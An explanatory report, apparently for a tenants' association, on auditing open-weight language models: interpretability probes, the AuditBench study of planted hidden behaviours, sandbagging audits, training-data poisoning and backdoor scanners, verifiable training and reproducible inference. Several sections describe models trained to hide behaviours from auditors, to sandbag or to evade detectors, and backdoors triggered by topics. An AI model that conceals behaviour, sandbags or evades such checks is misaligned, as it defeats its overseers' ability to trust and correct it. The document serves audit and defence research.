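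The simplest way to read activations is a probe. A researcher collects activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fits a formula that separates the two groups:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of fitted numbers that set how much each activation counts, and b is a constant. The probe scores the activations for a new piece of text. A high score means the activations resemble those from the dishonest examples, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. Taylor, Black and colleagues (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025) found that harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, could set off a probe for deception.

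A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that breaks a language model's activations down into thousands of features. Researchers work out what each feature represents from the text that activates it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied the method to models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger phrase. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. To show that a feature causes a behaviour, a researcher has to suppress it and see whether the behaviour stops. In the study, suppressing some of the features stopped the language switch.

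Control cases matter just as much. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a hidden response to the word "playfully". The model's active features changed when the word appeared, but they also changed between harmless texts, so the researchers could not conclude that they had found the hidden behaviour.

Auditors can run some internal tests without prompting the model. If a model is a fine-tuned version of another, they can subtract the original weights from the new ones and study the difference. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) combines this difference with a second signal to flag copies that someone has altered to remove refusals. The method requires a trusted copy of the original, and a model trained specifically to evade the detector can get past it.

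False alarms are another problem. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for hidden behaviour by comparing a suspect model's weight changes with those of clean models. In one trial it wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their developers had trained them in smaller steps than the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes fixed this, but an auditor who downloads a stranger's model may not know what other training differences to correct for.

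A comparison also shows only what changed. If the original model already had a problem, the problem is in both sets of weights and doesn't appear in the difference. The association could use this method to check a fine-tuned Gemma, but not Google's original Gemma, for which it would have no reference weights.

### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

The best evidence on how well these tools work comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, and measured how often an auditor found it. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invented citations on AI safety.

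The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations per model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
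| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many varied openings | 58.0% |
| The user's side of the conversation, generated in bulk | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, generated in bulk | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change what goes into the model. Tools that read or alter activations sometimes helped but did worse overall. On one set of models, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of runs in which the agent found a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16, but two of the prompting tools reached 15. So in this study, having the weights helped most by guaranteeing full control over the input, which many hosted services don't offer.

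Part of the trouble was that the agent used the internal tools badly. When a model's activations were altered to make it more honest, it often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. In another case, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the right area, programming problems, but the agent never guessed the behaviour. A better auditor might learn more from the same tools.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then gone through the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. An auditor who downloads an unfamiliar model can't know which group it resembles.

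A real audit would probably be harder than this test. The agent was told that every model had a hidden behaviour, and it had ten guesses. The set included no clean models, so the study couldn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour that wasn't there. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually in training. But some planted behaviours may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, and found that only seven clearly showed their intended behaviour. Its own detection method, which involves further training, worked on all seven.

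A later method trains the model to describe its own behaviours. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes any of those copies describe what it has learned. With this add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the revised AuditBench results put the best prompting tool at 58%, so the improvement may be very small. The add-on works only on models derived from the same original.

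Human auditors have struggled too. At the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor and colleagues asked a team to identify models that hid their true abilities during tests. The team had the weights and weeks' worth of working hours, but misjudged most of the five models, even after the rules allowed it to train them. The test was deliberately hard, because an opposing team had built the models to mislead the auditors.

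### Why a clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data with documents that teach the model to respond to the trigger. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more data, about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

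The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally.

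The study's results undermine the idea that a huge training set protects a model by diluting the poison, but they don't show that anyone could poison a finished assistant this easily. Souly and colleagues studied only simple behaviours, in models much smaller than the largest open ones, and did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

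Backdoors show how little an auditor can learn from the weights alone. Someone with the training data could search it for strange documents, and someone with the full training process could also replay some of the steps. Someone with only the weights has no documents to search, and a test will reveal a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 70,000 years.

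Scanners therefore try to recover the trigger from the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that takes the model files and returns a ranked list of possible triggers, without prior knowledge of the backdoor. It first prompts the model with the special markers that structure a chat, because poisoned models tend to respond with fragments of the examples that poisoned them. It then tests suspicious strings from those fragments. A string ranks high if the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs each part of the input) concentrates on it and the output becomes much more predictable.

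Scanning works quite well on backdoors that always produce the same output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, though, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of such models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean some 30,000 wrongly flagged models across a site the size of Hugging Face.

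The scanner also exploits the fact that a backdoor often responds to an incomplete or garbled version of its trigger. But in two of Souly and colleagues' experiments, models mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger, so an attacker may be able to make a backdoor precise enough to be harder to find.

Triggers that are not fixed phrases are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt to see whether it would leak the trigger. Only one text, a question about a book title, related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner rather than the complete tool, but it suggests that a scanner could easily miss a backdoor that responds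 to a subject or a tone.

Reese and colleagues were more pessimistic after a research programme of several years for the US intelligence agencies. They found that statistical inspection of the weights works best on small models with clean reference models to compare against, and gets much worse as models grow. For large language models, they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. Microsoft's results on models of up to 14 billion parameters suggest that this is too pessimistic for fixed triggers, but it still looks about right for triggers based on a topic or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues also describe completely removing a detected backdoor without damaging the model as an unsolved problem.

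### How many models anyone examines

Open weights make some outside scrutiny possible, as supporters of open models often argue. Microsoft's scanner can't run without the weights, and outsiders can build on AuditBench because its models are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones.

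But most of the studies above examined models that the researchers had altered themselves, so they show how well the tools work and very little about the models people download. CAISI's assessment is an exception, but its comparison of overall capabilities covered 35 models, several of them closed, while Hugging Face hosts about 3 million. Casper and colleagues list testing even thousands of models as an unsolved problem, because it takes a lot of computing power, designs vary, and new models constantly arrive.

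Developers don't report much testing of their own either. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone deliberately modifies the model to make it harmful. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them. Outsiders who run these tests themselves can face legal risks, since some major developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety researchers.

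Fewer than 3,000 models account for about half of all downloads, so a few hundred careful audits could cover a large share of what people use. That makes the gap smaller than the 3 million figure suggests. The harder problem is that people often run a modified copy. CAISI tested an 8-bit GLM-5.2 from the developer's page, while a volunteer group might run a 4-bit version that a stranger has repackaged. Casper and colleagues include quantization among the changes that can weaken a model's safety, so an audit of the original doesn't show whether the copy is safe. If the association picked a little-known fine-tune, its lawyer's 200 questions might well be the model's first independent test.

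## What does publishing the training data and process add?

If the tenants' association stays with Apertus, its members can find out whether a particular document was in the training data. A fully open release also lets outsiders follow how a model changed during training and test some of the developer's claims about copyright. But it doesn't prove that the developer followed the published recipe. In September 2026, the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a small model meant to supply that proof.

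### Four open training records

In 2023, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of small models, along with checkpoints from throughout training and the exact order of the training data. Although nobody would build an assistant on Pythia now, researchers can still use the checkpoints and data order to run experiments.

Ai2's Olmo models are a more recent example. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release of every intermediate checkpoint, the text mixes Ai2 trained on, and the larger pools they came from, including 9 trillion tokens for pre-training. Marin, a community project that works in a public GitHub repository, released a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. Donaghy and colleagues class it with Olmo, Apertus and Pythia as a model whose data and recipe are public.

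Apertus's developers made the current version, 1.5, by training the 2025 models further, on about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the larger one. An auditor who wants to know everything the association's model was trained on therefore needs the training records for both versions.

### Searching for a passage

Nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, so an auditor needs a searchable index. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, built one for the first Apertus models with Elasticsearch, a widely used search program. The index can find an exact phrase, or the same phrase with a few other words in between. Building and testing it took less than 0.1% of the computing power used for training. But the work ran on one of the world's largest supercomputers, and the index of the English web pages alone takes up about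 16 terabytes, so a volunteer group would have to ask someone else to run the search.

The index covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens, so a passage missing from it may still have been in the rest. A passage in the index may also not have been used to train the model, because the index includes collections from which the developers only took samples.

Counting hits for obscene words can be misleading. A search for a list of such words returned 202.5 million hits for French and 14.9 million for German, but three words accounted for 189.6 million of the French hits. One of the three, "con", means "with" in Italian and Spanish, and another, "bitte", means "please" in German. Unless the search covered only French pages, most of those hits are probably ordinary foreign text.

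Altemir Mariñas and colleagues warn that many of the most common matches are general words such as "dying", which developers can't remove without damaging the model. Their search for chemical terms was more informative. Rare terms tied to making chemical weapons appeared in substantial numbers in non-English text, so a developer who filtered only the English text would miss them.

### Tracing an answer back to training text

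A search starts from a passage that someone already has in mind. OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer and looks for training documents that contain the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works for Ai2's models, including one trained on 3.2 billion documents:

1. The program finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
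2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, which it estimates by multiplying together how common each token is. From an answer of 458 tokens it keeps 23.
3. For each stretch, it fetches up to ten documents.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the question and answer.

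Finding the matches is fast because the index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it. A phrase can then be looked up like a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the number of remaining entries, so searching 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons. The first three steps together took 4.5 seconds on average.

When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace found those words in the training data and let the user open the page they came from. In another case, a calculation in the model's answer to a competition maths problem appeared word for word in the post-training examples.

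Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document isn't necessarily the cause of an answer, or evidence that the answer is right. If fifty websites repeat the same mistake about withholding rent, a wrong answer will have plenty of matches. To show that a document caused an answer, researchers would need to retrain the model without the document or estimate its influence mathematically. Liu and colleagues consider that the usual method of estimating influence takes too much computation for trillions of tokens.

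Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share. An assistant that paraphrases a statute would probably cause the same problem.

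### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can show when it acquired a behaviour. Apertus 1.5's developers published a checkpoint from the end of each stage of its later training. If the association found that the finished model tended to side with landlords, a researcher could put the same questions to each checkpoint, find the stage at which the tendency appeared, and read the training examples from that stage.

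A record of the data order also lets researchers test how training on particular documents changes a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used Pythia's record, along with a model they trained themselves, to show that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just been trained on. They could test this on Pythia only because they knew which documents were used between two checkpoints.

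Apertus's developers also added material to the training data for outsiders to study, including a small amount of deliberately poisoned text. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) included passages from freely usable books between 1 and 128 times to measure how much repetition it takes before a model reproduces a text verbatim. During training, the software left some randomly chosen tokens out of its error calculation, so the model was never trained to predict a complete passage. This largely prevented verbatim reproduction, even of passages included 128 times.

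### Checking claims about copyright and consent

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. To honour these requests, Hernández-Cano and colleagues ranked web domains by how much text they contributed and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. They collected these domains' robots.txt files as of January 2025 and removed blocked pages from crawls going back to 2013. This filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. A newspaper that blocked AI crawlers can search for its own articles in the published data to see whether the filter worked.

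The published rules also show the limits of the claim. If the developers couldn't obtain a site's robots.txt file, they treated its pages as usable. *Apertus 1.5* reports that in one large collection of web pages with images, removing only the sites known to object cut about 2% of the material, while keeping only sites in the robots.txt records would have cut about 96%. Some image collections record only where an image was hosted, and the developers say they can't apply opt-outs to those.

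The developers excluded datasets with non-commercial or research-only licences and list the licence of every dataset they used. But a dataset's licence doesn't settle the rights in every page it contains, and permission to crawl a page isn't a copyright licence for its content. Writers can use the open record to check whether their work is in the datasets, but would need a court to decide whether the use was lawful.

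Anyone can check the privacy filters in the same way. The filters for the first Apertus models replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers. They didn't remove names, so the data could still include the name of a tenant from an online court record.

### Why a published recipe isn't proof

All of these checks assume that the model learned only from the published data. A developer could leave a dataset off the list deliberately or get the list wrong by mistake. In the first attempt to train the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, the software silently skipped the high-quality English web pages, the mathematics and the code, because the files were scattered across personal folders with no single list. The run also used too high a learning rate. The model's text abilities got worse, and the developers discarded the run and started again. A smaller omission might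 not have affected the test scores, and the published list would then have been wrong without anyone knowing.

The obvious way to check that a model came from the published data and process is to repeat the training and compare the weights. This is extremely expensive, and the weights would differ even if the published account were accurate, because of the way computers round numbers.

Most of a model's numbers are in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

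(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first sum, rounding removes each 0.4 as soon as the computer adds it. In the second, the two small numbers together are large enough to change the rounded result. The same thing happens in BF16, the 16-bit format used for OPEN-1B's weights, where 256 + 1 + 1 comes to 256 or 258, depending on which pair the computer adds first.

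The order of addition depends on the hardware. An ordinary processor may add a long list of numbers from one end to the other, while a graphics processor splits the list among thousands of units and combines their subtotals in its own pattern. Chips also differ in how often they round. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 when it rounds once at the end, but 0.01 when it rounds the product first.

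Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small rounding differences carry forward and can grow. If an auditor repeats the training and gets slightly different weights, the cause could be rounding or a few hundred undeclared documents in the training data.

A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and most machine-learning software has a setting for this. But few auditors own a copy of the developer's cluster, so they need computations that are bitwise reproducible, meaning that they give exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware, such as an Nvidia processor and an Apple laptop.

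### How OPEN-1B makes training repeatable

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 Nvidia H100 processors, which took 29.5 days including interruptions.

Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every kind of hardware and always rounds a × b + c twice. Where chips behave differently, the library follows the least capable one. For example, Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the others do the same. The 48 processors also combine their results in a fixed order. Each random number depends only on a starting number and its position in the sequence, so every machine gets the same ones.

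The model also had to read the data in the same order. In ordinary training, changing the number of processors changes which documents the model reads together. OPEN-1B's software instead arranges all the text into one sequence of numbered windows, each covering 4,096 tokens of input. The sequence depends only on the seed and the data files.

The software then assigns each window to a processor by dividing the window's number by the number of processors and taking the remainder. Window 30 goes to processor 30 in a cluster of 48 and to processor 6 in a cluster of 24, but it contains the same text and belongs to the same training step in both.

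At each step, the software computes a hash of the data, the weights and the other numbers that training uses. A hash is a short string that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. Gensyn published these hashes, along with a full checkpoint every 100 steps.

To check a step, an auditor loads a checkpoint on a single machine and rebuilds the windows for the next step. The machine does the work of the 48 processors one after another, adds up the results in the cluster's order, updates the weights and computes the hash. If the hash matches the published one, the step happened as declared. Checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so checking a step halfway between two of them presumably means replaying about 50 steps.

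One machine can't realistically replay the whole run. In Gensyn's tests, eight H100s processed about 40,000 tokens per second. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 16 minutes for a typical step of 4.7 million tokens and two and a half years for all 400 billion, and a laptop would take far longer.

Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check different steps until they have covered all 80,957. If k of the N steps are false and the auditors check m steps at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

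1 − (1 − k/N)^m

If 1% of the training steps were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one step were false, the chance would be about 0.4%. A single step can hold more than the 250 poisoned documents that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, though nobody has shown that they would work if a model were trained on them all at once. A partial audit is therefore likely to expose large-scale deception but could easily miss a backdoor.

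Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outsiders have checked. When they restarted the run after interruptions, they checked some steps themselves by comparing the hashes of repeated steps with the original hashes. But they did this on their own cluster, so it is better evidence of determinism than of reproducibility on other hardware.

### What reproducibility costs

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as much computing time as training with an optimised version of PyTorch, the standard software. On the full cluster, their system processed 217,500 tokens per second, compared with 1.136 million for PyTorch.

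That estimate understates how much slower OPEN-1B is because it leaves out the hashing, which reduced the speed to 169,400 tokens per second, nearly seven times slower than PyTorch. OPEN-1B also does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while the PyTorch version used 16 bits. When both used 16 bits, the gap was almost ninefold. Gensyn hopes to eliminate most of the hashing delay by computing the hashes on the graphics processors.

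Even a fivefold increase in computing costs would be hard to justify for a large model. Sanders and Schneier estimated that the computing behind Apertus cost $36 million to $100 million, and five times that is $180 million to $500 million. The overhead might be different at that scale, but a public institution is unlikely to pay anywhere near that much for auditability alone.

### What a complete audit would prove

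If auditors replayed every step successfully, they would know that the declared data and process produced OPEN-1B's weights. They could rule out a secret dataset, which nobody can do for Olmo or Apertus.

Replaying the training would not show that the declared data are harmless. About 80% of OPEN-1B's data came from web pages that other groups had collected, and Gensyn added only light filtering. If someone planted poisoned pages that those groups then collected, the replay would only confirm that the model was trained on them.

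Having every training document does not show an auditor what effect the documents had on the model, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". The collection contains 332 million documents, and reading one a minute without a break would take more than 600 years. A complete audit would still help someone investigating a backdoor, because the cause would have to be in the published data or the training process.

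The software is another weak point. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps "proprietary" in their conclusion, but also say they have released the full training code. If auditors can run the library but not read it, they have to trust Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's work. A check with a second library, written independently to the same rules, would be much more convincing.

OPEN-1B is also too weak for the housing assistant. It averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an older Ai2 model of similar size. Much of the gap is probably because OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as many tokens. OPEN-1B is also only a base model, and any further training would need its own audit.

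### Cheaper checks that allow for rounding

Earlier researchers accepted that a repeated run would never match exactly. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep a log of their checkpoints and the order of their data. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the result if it is close enough:

distance(W, W′) < δ

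W is the logged checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's version, and δ is the difference the verifier allows for rounding. Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check work done by hired computers. They argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as honest training.

Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original proposal, refuted that argument in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) by showing how to fake a log for much less. The verifier's allowance for rounding differences in honest training also left room for invented steps. To save money, the verifier checked only the largest changes in the weights, and an attacker could control which changes were largest. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better understanding of how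 training works.

Proof-of-training-data, the method Choi and colleagues proposed, is meant to verify which data went into a model. It relies on the temporary improvement they observed in Pythia and their own model. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on d

If the developer trained on d just before saving W, this number should jump. The verifier tests about 1% of the documents from each part of the run, which takes about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. The developer must also derive the seed from a hash of the dataset, so changing one document reshuffles all of them. This prevents the developer from arranging the data to fit a false account.

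In tests on a model with 124 million parameters, the method detected logs spliced together from two runs and missing data, even when the developer had skipped only 5% of the documents in one part of the run. Added data is harder to catch because the verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. The verifier has to spot an unusually large change in the weights and then repeat that part of the training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition to a few parts of the run and can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

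Only exact replay could expose a few hundred undeclared documents, because it doesn't have to allow for rounding. But proof-of-training-data may be more realistic for companies that won't publish their data, because a trusted verifier can examine the data confidentially and the developer can use ordinary training software. Google might let a regulator check a future Gemma this way, if it kept the necessary records during training. The check would cover pre-training but not reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance, so part of the training that turns a base model into an assistant would remain unverified.

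## Can others repeat an answer and confirm which model gave it?

OPEN-1B's hashes let outsiders check a model's training but not the answers it gives afterwards, which matter more to someone with a complaint. Suppose the member with the broken heating gets advice from the housing assistant that she can stop paying rent altogether, and her landlord starts eviction proceedings. The volunteers will want to repeat the question to see whether they get the same advice. If they pay a company to run the model, they will also want to know whether that model produced the answer.

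### Why the same question gets different answers

Random sampling is the most familiar reason a model's answer changes between runs. At any temperature above 0, repeating an answer requires the same temperature and the same seed, which is the starting number for the random draws. At temperature 0, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so the answer should never change, but in practice it often does.

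Sometimes the model receives different input even though the member typed the same question. The volunteers may have reworded the system prompt or replaced a leaflet without her knowing, or a provider may have added its own instructions.

The choice of serving program can greatly affect a model's test scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five of these programs with a standard reference program, using the same weights, settings and hardware, temperature 0, and one question at a time. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, scored 78.5% on a maths test with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Most gaps were much smaller. Qwen3 4B's scores on the same test all fell within 0.4 points of each other.

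Pape and colleagues traced the differences partly to default settings, which users can correct, and partly to rounding. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs, so safety test results from one program may not hold for another.

Different chips also round numbers differently. When the researchers switched from Nvidia H100 processors to L40s, the largest gap between programs was 17.2 points, close to the 16.6 points on the H100s. The software seems to have mattered more than the chip in this study.

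### How other people's questions change an answer

The least obvious reason an answer may not repeat is how busy the server is. Servers process several people's requests together in a batch to keep the processor occupied. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the batch size can change each person's answer.

The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one small difference can alter the rest of an answer.

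The lab traced the cause to the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor. When many requests are waiting, a kernel can give each of the processor's units a whole sum to add up. With only a few requests, most units would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts and then adds the subtotals. The new grouping changes the rounding, and if two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can decide which one the model picks. A common explanation had been that the units finish in a different order each time, but when the lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times, it got exactly the same result every time.

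A batch-invariant kernel groups the numbers the same way no matter how many requests arrive. Suppose the model must combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens. An ordinary kernel might split them into four parts of 250 at one moment and a different number at another. The lab's method always uses parts of 256, which gives three full parts and one of 232.

With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

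*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens across 1,319 school maths problems. Changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of them, or 2.5%. This would barely change an average score, but somebody could have relied on one of those 33 answers.

Batch invariance makes a server deterministic, but it doesn't make results match across different chips, as OPEN-1B's software does.

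### What serving programs offer now

The serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have deterministic modes that users must switch on, described in vLLM's *Batch Invariance* and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. *Batch Invariance* still describes vLLM's mode as beta. vLLM's mode runs on recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors, and its list of tested models includes gpt-oss-20b but not Apertus or Gemma 4. Both programs accept a seed, so users can also repeat answers at temperatures above 0.

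These modes work better for some models than for others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores for every possible next token stayed identical, bit for bit, when the batch and other serving details changed. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched in every comparison under vLLM's mode. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every type of test. A tiny difference in scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these results don't show how often the text would differ. But they are a reason for the association to test Gemma 4 before relying on this feature.

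Estimates of how much deterministic inference slows a model vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34%. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token on servers with four processors. Determinism poses a further problem for shared servers. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in a whole batch's output when just one request needed determinism, because every request then had to use the slower kernels.

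Newer research systems keep the fast kernels and control how the server uses them. Detent took 4–17% longer than normal. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of each batch, which added 5.4–6.9% overhead. *CoRun* (2026) also controls batch shape, and handled 15–324% more work than batch-invariant serving.

With about 17 questions a day, the association has the simpler option of processing them one at a time. It should also turn off prefix caching, which saves time by reusing stored results when prompts begin with the same text. In tests by Qin and colleagues, ordinary vLLM produced matching scores in only 3 of 14 such cases with Llama 3.1 8B.

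The volunteers should still check the result by asking all 200 test questions twice. When Pape and colleagues ran Qwen3 4B one question at a time, its maths, science and coding scores stayed the same across all twelve runs with a program called llama.cpp, but varied slightly with vLLM.

### Compressed copies

A 4-bit copy of a model can give the same answer every time and still answer differently from the original, because its weights are different. Publishers often claim that the loss is negligible, citing nearly equal test scores for the copy and the original.

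A model and its compressed copy can get the same score even when many of their answers differ. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) analysed 1,707 published comparisons, each between a model and its compressed copy on one task. The median change in score was 2.2 points, but a median of 12% of answers went from right to wrong or the reverse, and most of these changes cancelled out. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

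In August 2026, Singh also published an audit of claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. Sixteen claims from research papers, model cards and software companies' documentation met the audit's rules for inclusion. None of the 16 sources had published the item-by-item outputs needed to check its claim, though three had published such outputs for other tasks. None had stated in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, and five reported too little for any numerical assessment.

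The audit doesn't show that the claims are false. Of the 11 that Singh could assess, ten rested on enough test questions to detect a difference of about two points. The eleventh depended on an assumption about how many answers had changed. Sixteen sources are too few to represent the field. But the missing outputs are a problem, because without them nobody else can count the changed answers.

Singh's formula gives the number of questions needed to show that two models' scores differ by less than a chosen margin:

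n = (2.49 × √d / m)²

Here d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, and m is the margin. The formula gives the test an 80% chance of success if the models' true scores are equal. With d at 12% and a margin of 2 points, the test needs about 1,855 questions. The association's 200 questions are enough only for a margin of about 6 points, or about 4 points if d is 4.8%, as it was for the recent copies in Singh's data.

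Its lawyer can learn more from the same test by reading the answers that changed. At those rates, 10 to 24 answers would change, and reading them would take an afternoon.

Some compressed files don't work at all, a problem *Broken on Arrival* (2026) studies in public model collections. The association would do better to make its own 4-bit copy from the developer's weights and record the exact software and settings. Some compression methods also use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh compared two such methods and found that changing only the randomly chosen text reversed which one scored higher in five of eight tests, so the volunteers should record that sample too.

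### Testing which model a provider serves

If the association paid a provider to run Gemma 4 31B, the provider could save money by using a compressed copy or sending some questions to a smaller model. Because the weights are public, the volunteers could run the original model themselves, on a rented machine if necessary, and compare its answers with the provider's.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical way to do this. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each and with the same settings. The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. It then calculates

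distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the provider's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

Each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the same model wrote both groups, the distance should be close to zero. To see how large the distance can get by chance, the tester repeats the calculation with two groups of answers from the trusted copy.

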